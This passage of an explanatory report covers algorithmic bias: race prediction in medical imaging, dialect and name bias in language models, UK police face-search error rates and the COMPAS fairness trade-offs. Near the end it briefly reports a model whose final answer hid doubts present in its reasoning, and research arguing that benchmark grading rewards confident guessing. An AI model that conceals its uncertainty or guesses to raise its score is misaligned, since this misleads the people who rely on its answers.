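| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |

The obvious correlates therefore explain little of the result, even in combination. The researchers also tried to locate the information within the image. Removing the brightest areas, which show bone, made little difference. One ninth of an image was usually almost as informative as the whole, and networks did better than chance on images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. Gichoya and colleagues never identified the feature or features responsible, so nobody knows what a developer would have to remove.

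Race is easier to predict from some kinds of images than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but their predictions of race were weaker and did not carry over well between institutions. The race predictions seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients, which makes this case closer to the hiring example.

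#### Information a model has and information it uses

A network trained to detect disease may also contain information about race. To check, researchers freeze the network, replace its final layer and train the new layer to predict race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images all contained substantial information about demographic traits such as age, race and sex.

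That does not prove that the original model used the information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why with an example of coloured shapes. A network might tell blue from orange by combining two features of each shape. A different combination of the same features might separate crosses from circles. Someone could then retrain the final layer to recognise shapes perfectly, even though the original network did not use shape to decide colour.

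A more demanding test is to vary how much information about a trait the network contains and see whether its fairness also changes. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes such a method.

### Underdiagnosis and the dispute over its cause

The main reason to worry that models use race is that their errors differ between racial groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three large public collections of chest X-rays, separately and together. They measured how often the networks gave the label "no finding", meaning no disease, to patients who did have a disease, which this report calls the false negative rate for disease.

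In MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 371,858 images from Boston, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. MIMIC-CXR was the only one of the three collections that recorded race and insurance.

The networks also wrongly reported disease less often in the groups they underdiagnosed, so they tended towards "no finding" for these groups. If poor image quality or noisy data had simply made the groups harder to classify, both kinds of error should have been more common.

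The NIH collection was an exception, with a higher false negative rate for men than for women and the highest rate for patients over 80, although the test set had very few suitable images from that age group. The pattern also changed when the researchers measured how often a "no finding" result was wrong. The networks then did better for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. Fewer young patients are ill, so a young patient with a "no finding" result is less likely to have a missed disease.

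#### The objection

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that these results do not show the networks were biased. Their first reason was the mix of patients. In CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, 7% to 9% of images from women over 40 had the "no finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. When groups differ this much, a single threshold for everyone is likely to produce different error rates, even if the signs of disease look the same in every group.

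Their second point is that the labels may repeat doctors' mistakes. Suppose 100 patients in a group have a disease and their doctors missed 20 of them. A network that has learned to miss the same 20 will appear to make no mistakes, because its predictions match the records, while a network that detects all 100 will appear to make 20 mistakes. If doctors underdiagnose some groups, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also suspected, a test based on the doctors' reports can't reliably tell a fair network from an unfair one.

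The harm to a patient sent home with an untreated illness is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. Developers can correct for a different mix of patients by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds, but if the labels are wrong, someone has to label the images again.

#### A partial answer

Glocker and colleagues tested the first point by resampling the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rate. The table shows the share of ill patients that their networks missed.

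| Collection and task | Test images | White patients missed | Black patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, any disease | Original | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, any disease | Resampled | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, any disease | Original | 19% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, any disease | Resampled | 20% | 21% |
| CheXpert, fluid around the lung | Original | 23% | 29% |
| CheXpert, fluid around the lung | Resampled | 22% | 28% |
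| MIMIC-CXR, fluid around the lung | Original | 16% | 21% |
| MIMIC-CXR, fluid around the lung | Resampled | 15% | 20% |

For disease in general, the racial gap almost vanished, so the objection seems largely right about the best-known result. But the gap for fluid around the lung barely changed. The networks distinguished patients with fluid from those without it about as well among Black patients as among White patients, and produced fewer false alarms for Black patients, so their scores for Black patients were too low relative to the shared threshold. The remaining gap might come from wrong labels or differences in disease severity, which resampling can't correct, or from the networks' use of race.

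### Vision-language models compared with radiologists

Newer medical models learn from X-rays paired with doctors' reports, so they do not need a separate label for each disease and could, in principle, avoid some of the errors in those labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

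On 666 images from CheXpert, the model detected three conditions about as accurately as three board-certified radiologists, or better. But its false negative rate varied more than theirs by sex, age and race. The gaps were particularly large between White men and Black women.

This is stronger evidence against the model than a gap in error rates alone. The radiologists saw the same images, so the mix of patients can't fully explain why the model's gaps were larger than theirs. The correct answers also came from expert readers rather than software. The main weakness is the small test set. Black patients make up only about 5% of all CheXpert images, so the racial comparison may depend on a few dozen people.

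The Spanish collection was much larger, with 39,053 test images, but did not record race. Of 48 findings that the model could detect reasonably well, 31 had false negative rates that differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women, and 45 had rates that differed by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and people over 80.

CheXzero also contained information about race, with an AUROC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients in a balanced set of 480 images. The radiologists did only slightly better than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information contributes to the unequal errors, but the coloured-shapes argument applies here too. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found that general-purpose language models can also respond to a patient's race and sex when a radiology case mentions them outright.

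### Dialect and style in written text

The way someone writes can reveal their race, class and education. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied how language models respond to African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They adapted a method from linguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners judge a speaker who says the same thing in different dialects.

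The researchers' texts included 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. For example, a tweet about bad dreams contains the phrase "be feelin too real", which is translated as "feel too real". The researchers put each text into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

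The twelve models, of which GPT-4 was the newest, associated the dialect with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In two imaginary trials, the defendant's text was the only evidence:

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence to death for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

To check whether the models were reacting to dialects in general or to non-standard spelling, Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text. Neither reaction fully explained the effect.

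The same models gave much more positive answers when asked directly about African Americans. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses, seems to explain part of this difference. GPT-3.5, which had this training, described African Americans more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3, but its associations with the dialect had not clearly improved. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

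#### Newer models

Later tests have found the same bias in several newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the same pairs of tweets for twelve traits on a scale from 1 to 5. Given one tweet at a time, the models rated the African American English version lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones, but most differences were small or moderate. The differences generally grew when the models were given both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 they were 52% larger on average. The increase was weaker in some other versions of Llama, Meta's family of models.

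The choice between separate and joint ratings matters because employers often rank candidates against each other. Kondapally and colleagues also found that a model could give both versions the same score for intelligence but be more confident in the score for the standard English version. A system that ranked people partly by confidence would treat them differently despite their equal scores.

A much smaller test, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), used 15 pairs of sentences. Asked to choose between two jobs for the speaker, Claude Haiku chose janitor 14 times and software engineer once when the sentence was in African American English. For standard English, the split was 8 to 7. All the models in these two retests are smaller or older than the strongest systems of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those systems.

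#### When the text contains relevant facts

A tweet contains almost no evidence of whether someone committed a crime, so a model that has to answer can only rely on irrelevant cues. Priest (2026) tested a more realistic task in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*. Priest had language models rewrite real complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, with instructions to keep every fact the same. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should receive money, some other remedy or nothing.

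Writers who sounded older, university-educated or better off did slightly better, but none of the gaps in how often people received money exceeded half a percentage point. Changes to the relevant facts, such as adding a documented error by the bank, had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changes in style.

Individual decisions were less stable than the group averages suggest. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Most of this variation was not consistently linked to the writer's apparent background, so it was closer to chance than to discrimination.

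The contrast with the imaginary trials suggests that style matters most when a model has little relevant evidence. But Priest did not test African American English, and a language model's imitation of working-class writing may be milder than real working-class writing. Rewriting every complaint in one neutral style removed most of the education and class gaps for one system but reversed two of the gaps for another, so hiding a proxy does not always have the intended effect.

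### Why studies of résumé screening disagree

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out identical applications under different names. The same method works on language models. The largest recent test, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), asked 14 models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview. It used 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, and made similar comparisons between men and women. The table shows the results for five of the models in percentage points. Positive numbers favour White candidates or men.

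| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White candidates. Its gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found among large US employers. Every later model either favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points, or showed no clear difference. Most later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

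Other studies also find that many models now favour women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across all its models combined, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), four of the five models gave Japanese résumés significantly higher scores when they had female names.

The results on race are less consistent. *FAIRE* (2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B scored résumés indicating a Black candidate 0.35 points lower than the original versions, and those indicating an Asian candidate 0.36 points lower. GPT-4o scored résumés indicating an Asian candidate 0.29 points higher than the originals.

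Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality as methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this account, but the study included only one model from 2023 and did not test the effect of training directly. Instructions can also matter. With one prompt meant to reduce bias, LLaMA 13B, another model from 2023, was up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

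Results for the same model also depend on how the test is designed. Llama 3.3 70B had no clear racial gap in the yes-or-no decisions that Gao and colleagues studied, yet it marked Black candidates down in *FAIRE*. That test compared each version with the original résumé, and the model marked down every racial group to some extent, so a direct comparison of Black and White candidates would show a different gap. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used résumés without names as its baseline. One model scored an underqualified candidate lower whenever the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or White person. Another scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either a male or a female name.

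The wording of a job advertisement can change the results too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models playing Black job seekers gave the lowest scores to advertisements with subtly exclusionary language, while gender made little difference. The paper measures how simulated applicants respond to advertisements, so it doesn't contradict a study of how models screen candidates.

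One possible reason a model can favour Black names and still penalize Black dialect is that developers have known for years that names can trigger discrimination, and they can easily test for it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common datasets for training on human feedback contain no examples that teach models to treat the two dialects equally. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse.

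Tests with paired names also leave out most input proxies. They keep the candidate's education and work history identical to isolate the effect of the name, but real applicants from different groups differ in where they studied, where they live and how they write. A screening system could pass such a test and still behave like the model with 25 facts. Courts may soon have to consider evidence about real applicants. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software many large US companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

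## How thresholds and base rates turn scores into unequal errors

Even with good data, the right label and no misleading inputs, a developer has to choose a threshold, and using the same one for everyone can produce very different error rates across groups. One cause is scores that run too high for one group, as in a face search that UK police use, where better software can close most of the gap. Error rates can also differ when scores are equally reliable for every group but the outcome is more common in one of them, which is the subject of the long dispute about COMPAS. For tools like COMPAS, mathematics limits how far any imperfect score can equalize error rates while staying equally reliable for every group.

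### Why a small shift in scores matters so much

Face search software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. Suppose it searches a database for people who aren't in it, and the highest scores from each search form a bell curve for each group. The curve is centred on 0.65 for group A and 0.72 for group B, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. Any of these scores above the threshold is a false positive.

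| Threshold | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16% | 66% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.13% | 5.5% | 41 |
| 0.9 | 0.00003% | 0.016% | Over 500 |

Raising the threshold helps both groups and almost eliminates the percentage-point difference between them, but it makes the ratio between them much larger. A ratio alone therefore gives little idea of how many people a system harms.

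### The face search on the Police National Database

UK police can use software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software lists the most similar faces. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match.

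It commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5. The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes searches for 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and White men and women.

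Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database. But a search with no threshold always returns somebody, even when the right person isn't in the database. The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches after leaving out the volunteer's own photograph. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one face above the threshold.

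| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The results follow the same pattern as the bell curves. When the threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the gap between Black and White subjects shrank from 39 percentage points to about 5, while the ratio grew from 4 to more than 100.

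At 0.8, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the figure for all Black subjects comes almost entirely from women. Among Asian subjects, the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), although that difference could be due to chance. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives, but it missed 13% of Black, 9% of White and 2% of Asian volunteers who were in the database. A miss doesn't harm a suspect who wants to avoid being identified, but it could matter to a victim of crime or the family of a missing person, since police also use the search to identify missing and dead people.

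#### Who a false positive harms

A false positive directly affects somebody in the database, who may become a suspect because they resemble the unidentified person in the photograph police are searching with. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so a high false positive rate for photographs of Black women mostly puts other Black women at risk.

How often that happens also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear at the top of the list at a threshold of 0.7 if the searched faces had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women make up about 1% of the arrests in its data but 9% of the people wrongly returned. White men make up 69% of the arrests and 29% of those wrongly returned.

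When the laboratory instead assumed equal numbers of searches for each group, the share of Black women rose to 37% and the share of White men fell to 4%. It concluded that the mix of searched faces can affect fairness more than bias in the software does. These estimates assume a database with equal numbers from each group, but the real one presumably contains far more White men, so its figures will differ.

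#### How far the test can be trusted

The volunteers included only 60 Black women and 51 Black men. The false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. The 0.04% rate for White subjects corresponds to roughly one search with a false positive. There is strong evidence that the software produced more false positives for Black and Asian people than for White people, but the exact ratio is very uncertain.

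The photographs were also better than many of the images police use. They were sharp and well framed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a CCTV image may show a small, blurred face at an angle. The laboratory notes that poorer images can change the range of scores, so a threshold that works well in the test may not suit real cases.

Database size also matters, because each additional photograph is another chance of a false match. In a later report, the laboratory used the rule that ten times as many photographs produce roughly ten times as many false positives, as long as the rate is low. The Police National Database is about 100 times as large as the test database, so at the same threshold it could produce many more false positives, depending on how many photographs it holds of people who resemble the person in the search. The test did not measure how many of these false positives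 officers would catch.

### Why police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, that the council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

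A drop that large is surprising, because in the test on the volunteers' photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct identifications only from 99% to 92%. Genuine matches may score lower when the police have poor images, in which case the higher threshold removed many useful leads. Or many of the earlier matches may have been wrong. The figures that Wilding and Boffey report are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. To judge whether the reversal was justified, police would need to know how many of the lost matches had identified the right person.

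The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office says the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches at the operational setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, or none at all. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that 74% of UK searches in the year to March 2026 returned a possible match. If that figure is comparable with the earlier ones, police have not returned to the stricter threshold.

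#### The replies

The Home Office said the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results only "in a limited set of circumstances". It argued that trained staff check every match and that nobody acts on a match alone. Police forces also reissued their training and guidance. Those checks may catch many errors, but a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, links the technology to a wrongful arrest in January 2026.

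In the data protection regulator's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

Cognitec pointed out that the police were using old software, version 5.5, which it released in 2020. By the time of the report, it had reached version 5.9. The company told Biometric Update, for *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that its upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. The laboratory's report covers only version 5.5, so it can't be used to check this claim.

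#### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and described the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest score for a wrong one was 3,051. At any threshold between those scores, the algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and produced no false positives, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

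Outside that range, differences reappeared. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although the differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference.

The new algorithm is much better on good photographs. But a perfect score in a test of this size does not rule out errors in use. The test included roughly 590 searches for Black women who were not in the database. Even if these searches were all independent, finding no errors would be compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.5%. Poorer images and a much larger database could also make the scores for right and wrong matches overlap.

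The Home Office planned to test the algorithm in police operations in early 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the police inspectorate still described the face search as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that the old software was still in use when inspectors examined it. That month, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government also promised legislation and a new independent oversight body.

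#### Live recognition

Police also use cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. Here a false positive affects the passer-by, whom officers may stop in the street. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory tested how well the system picked some of the same volunteers' faces out of real crowds. At a threshold of 55 and with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, the estimated rate of false alerts was about 1 in 5,700 people. With a watchlist of 1,800, it was about 1 in 57,000.

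The laboratory considered the system equitable at a threshold of 55, but not at 50 with the longer watchlist. The evidence for equity at 55 is weak, because only three volunteers set off a false alert at that threshold, even with a watchlist of 180,000. They were an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. Three cases are too few to show whether the false alert rate differs between groups.

### Results from the largest public tests

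In a 2019 report on 189 algorithms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes more. They tended to be highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data explain part of the problem.

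The gaps have persisted as accuracy has improved. CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the best-performing system as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These groups are at opposite extremes, so most differences will be smaller. A strict threshold also tends to produce large ratios, as the bell curves show.

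Absolute error rates have improved for at least one company. Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024, according to Biometric Update's account of NIST's results. This rate measures errors per pair of photographs, so it can't be compared directly with the laboratory's figures, which measure errors per search of a whole database.

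### How base rates change what a match means

How much police can trust a match from a face search also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of people police search for who are in the database.

Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women at the 0.8 threshold, and 100 of them are in the database. At the rates from the Cognitec test, the software would find 99 of the 100 and return somebody else for 89 of the other 900, so 53% of the searches with a result would include the right person. If 500 of the women were in the database, that share would be 91% with the same software. For 1,000 White people, the share would be over 99% in both cases.

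Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. Two groups can have the same PPV but very different false positive rates, so two opposing claims about COMPAS could both be correct.

### COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records, counting scores of 5 or more as higher risk. It argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because their false positive rate was almost twice that of White defendants.

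Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that these were the wrong error rates to compare. A judge does not know who will reoffend but does know the rating, and needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. By that standard, the ratings were similar for both races, and slightly more reliable for Black defendants when COMPAS rated them higher risk. ProPublica's published counts support both sides:

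| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk ratings that were right (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Low-risk ratings that were right | 65% | 71% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

The base rates in this table are too high. Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica had accidentally included too many people who reoffended. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%, and also lowers the share of higher-risk ratings that were correct. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

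### Why both standards can't be met

ProPublica wanted equal false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe wanted flags to be equally reliable. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both. The argument needs only the definitions of the error rates. In a group of N people with base rate p:

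1. The number who will reoffend is p × N.
2. The tool correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate.
3. For every correct flag, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones.
4. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, the last two parts of the formula are the same for both groups. The first part then makes the false positive rate higher in the group with the higher base rate.

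Suppose that 60% of flags are right in both groups and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders in both. With 1,000 people in each group:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 325 | 260 |
| Wrong flags | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The group with the higher base rate has more wrong flags, because it has more flags altogether, and fewer non-reoffenders to share them.

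Lowering this group's false positive rate to 29% would make the two groups unequal on one of the other measures. If the tool still missed 35% of reoffenders, 69% of its flags for this group would have to be right, compared with 60% for the other group, so a flag would be stronger evidence against someone from this group. If the PPV stayed at 60%, the tool would have to miss 57% of this group's reoffenders.

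#### The same conflict without a threshold

The problem exists even before a detailed score is reduced to "higher" or "low" risk, as Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who don't. Then:

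p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Suppose people who reoffend have an average score of 70% in each of two groups, whose base rates are 50% and 40%. The equation then gives people who don't reoffend an average score of 30% in the first group and 20% in the second. More generally, both averages can match across two groups only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, with a score of 100% for everyone who reoffends and 0% for everyone who doesn't.

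A calibrated score can sometimes equalise one of the two averages. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), by Geoff Pleiss and colleagues, describes a method that does this by making predictions worse for the group that had the better ones. It replaces the scores of some randomly chosen people in that group with the group's average.

### What unequal base rates can justify

The difference in base rates accounts for roughly 15 to 17 of the 21 percentage points between the false positive rates that ProPublica reported for Black and White defendants. If Black defendants had the base rate of White defendants, and the PPV and false negative rate stayed the same, their false positive rate would fall from 45% to 27%. If White defendants had the base rate of Black defendants, theirs would rise from 23% to 38%. The gap therefore doesn't prove that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores than their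 recorded arrest rates warranted.

That is a narrower defence than it may seem, because the base rates come from arrests, which may misstate how much each group offends.

The size of the gap also depends on how accurate the tool is. If 80% of flags were right and the tool missed only 20% of reoffenders, base rates of 50% and 40% would produce false positive rates of 20% and 13%. The gap would be 7 points instead of 14, and fewer people in both groups would be wrongly flagged, so base rates don't excuse errors that a developer could prevent with better information.

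Calibration, Northpointe's standard, is not enough to make a score fair. For example, a tool far cruder than COMPAS might ignore everything about defendants except their race, and give every Black defendant a risk of 51% and every White defendant a risk of 39%. On ProPublica's figures, it would be perfectly calibrated for both groups. But with a threshold of 50%, it would flag every Black defendant and no White defendants, so its false positive rates would be 100% and zero.

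The proofs don't determine where to set the threshold or what should happen to people flagged as higher-risk, so courts still have to decide both. If those people are offered drug treatment or help with housing instead of jail, a false negative may be worse than a false positive.

Differences in base rates, meaning how often each group appears in the database, could not have caused the gaps in the police face search, because the National Physical Laboratory calculated its false positive rates only from searches for people who were not in the database. The old software gave higher scores to wrong matches for some groups than for others. In the test, the Idemia algorithm eliminated the gaps by separating right matches from wrong ones perfectly at a suitable threshold. The impossibility proofs make an exception for perfect separation.

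## How language models' confidence fails by language and by identity

A credit model or a face search attaches a score to every prediction, but a chatbot produces text, and a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Researchers therefore have to measure a language model's confidence indirectly. They have found that this confidence is usually less reliable outside English and can change when a question mentions someone's sexual orientation or gender.

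### How to measure a language model's confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Most studies measure confidence in one of these ways:

- Token probability: in a multiple-choice test, the probability the model gives to the letter of its chosen option.
- Agreement: how often the model gives the same answer when researchers ask a question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
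- Stated confidence: how sure the model's own text says it is, as a percentage or in words such as "probably".

Suppose a model answers B in seven runs out of ten and C in the other three. Its agreement is 70%. Some researchers use entropy instead, which measures how spread out the answers are:

confidence = 1 − entropy of the answers / highest possible entropy

With four options, this formula gives 56% for the same seven-three split, so confidence figures from different studies are not always comparable.

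*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these measures for 23 open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement, hedging words and, last, stated percentages. Models favoured multiples of five and sometimes stated confidence below 25% on four-option questions, where a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. Calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French.

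Token probabilities work less well as a measure of confidence when a model writes a free-form answer, because they also depend on how common the wording is. There, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 54% for token probabilities and 49% for hedging words, so neither was much use.

Stated confidence also tends to stay high when questions get harder. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered 43% of expert-level physics questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 43%. When the researchers asked it to estimate its score without answering the questions, the ECE fell to 21%.

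Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the answer may leave out doubts that appear in the reasoning. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which a model's reasoning included several possible meanings of a question in Swahili, but its final response presented a solution without mentioning any doubt about what the question meant.

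### Why rare facts produce fluent errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from a text that mentions it. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear just once. Under a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements would be about people who aren't in the training set. A base model, which has learned to imitate its training text but has had no further training, will write about such people at a similar rate. It has to guess their birthdays, and only one of the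 365 possible dates is right for each person. About 20% of its statements about birthdays will therefore be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues proved a more precise version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the two middle terms add up to about 2 percentage points. If s is 20%, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ.

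The last term, δ, is a narrow measure of miscalibration, and standard training keeps it small. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because it would imitate its training text poorly. A well-calibrated base model with no information about someone's birthday would give each date a probability of about 1 in 365 and then write one of them anyway. The sentence it wrote would not show the uncertainty in its token probabilities.

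Developers train base models further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this training because of how the industry grades models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If the penalty were nine points, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence was above 90%.

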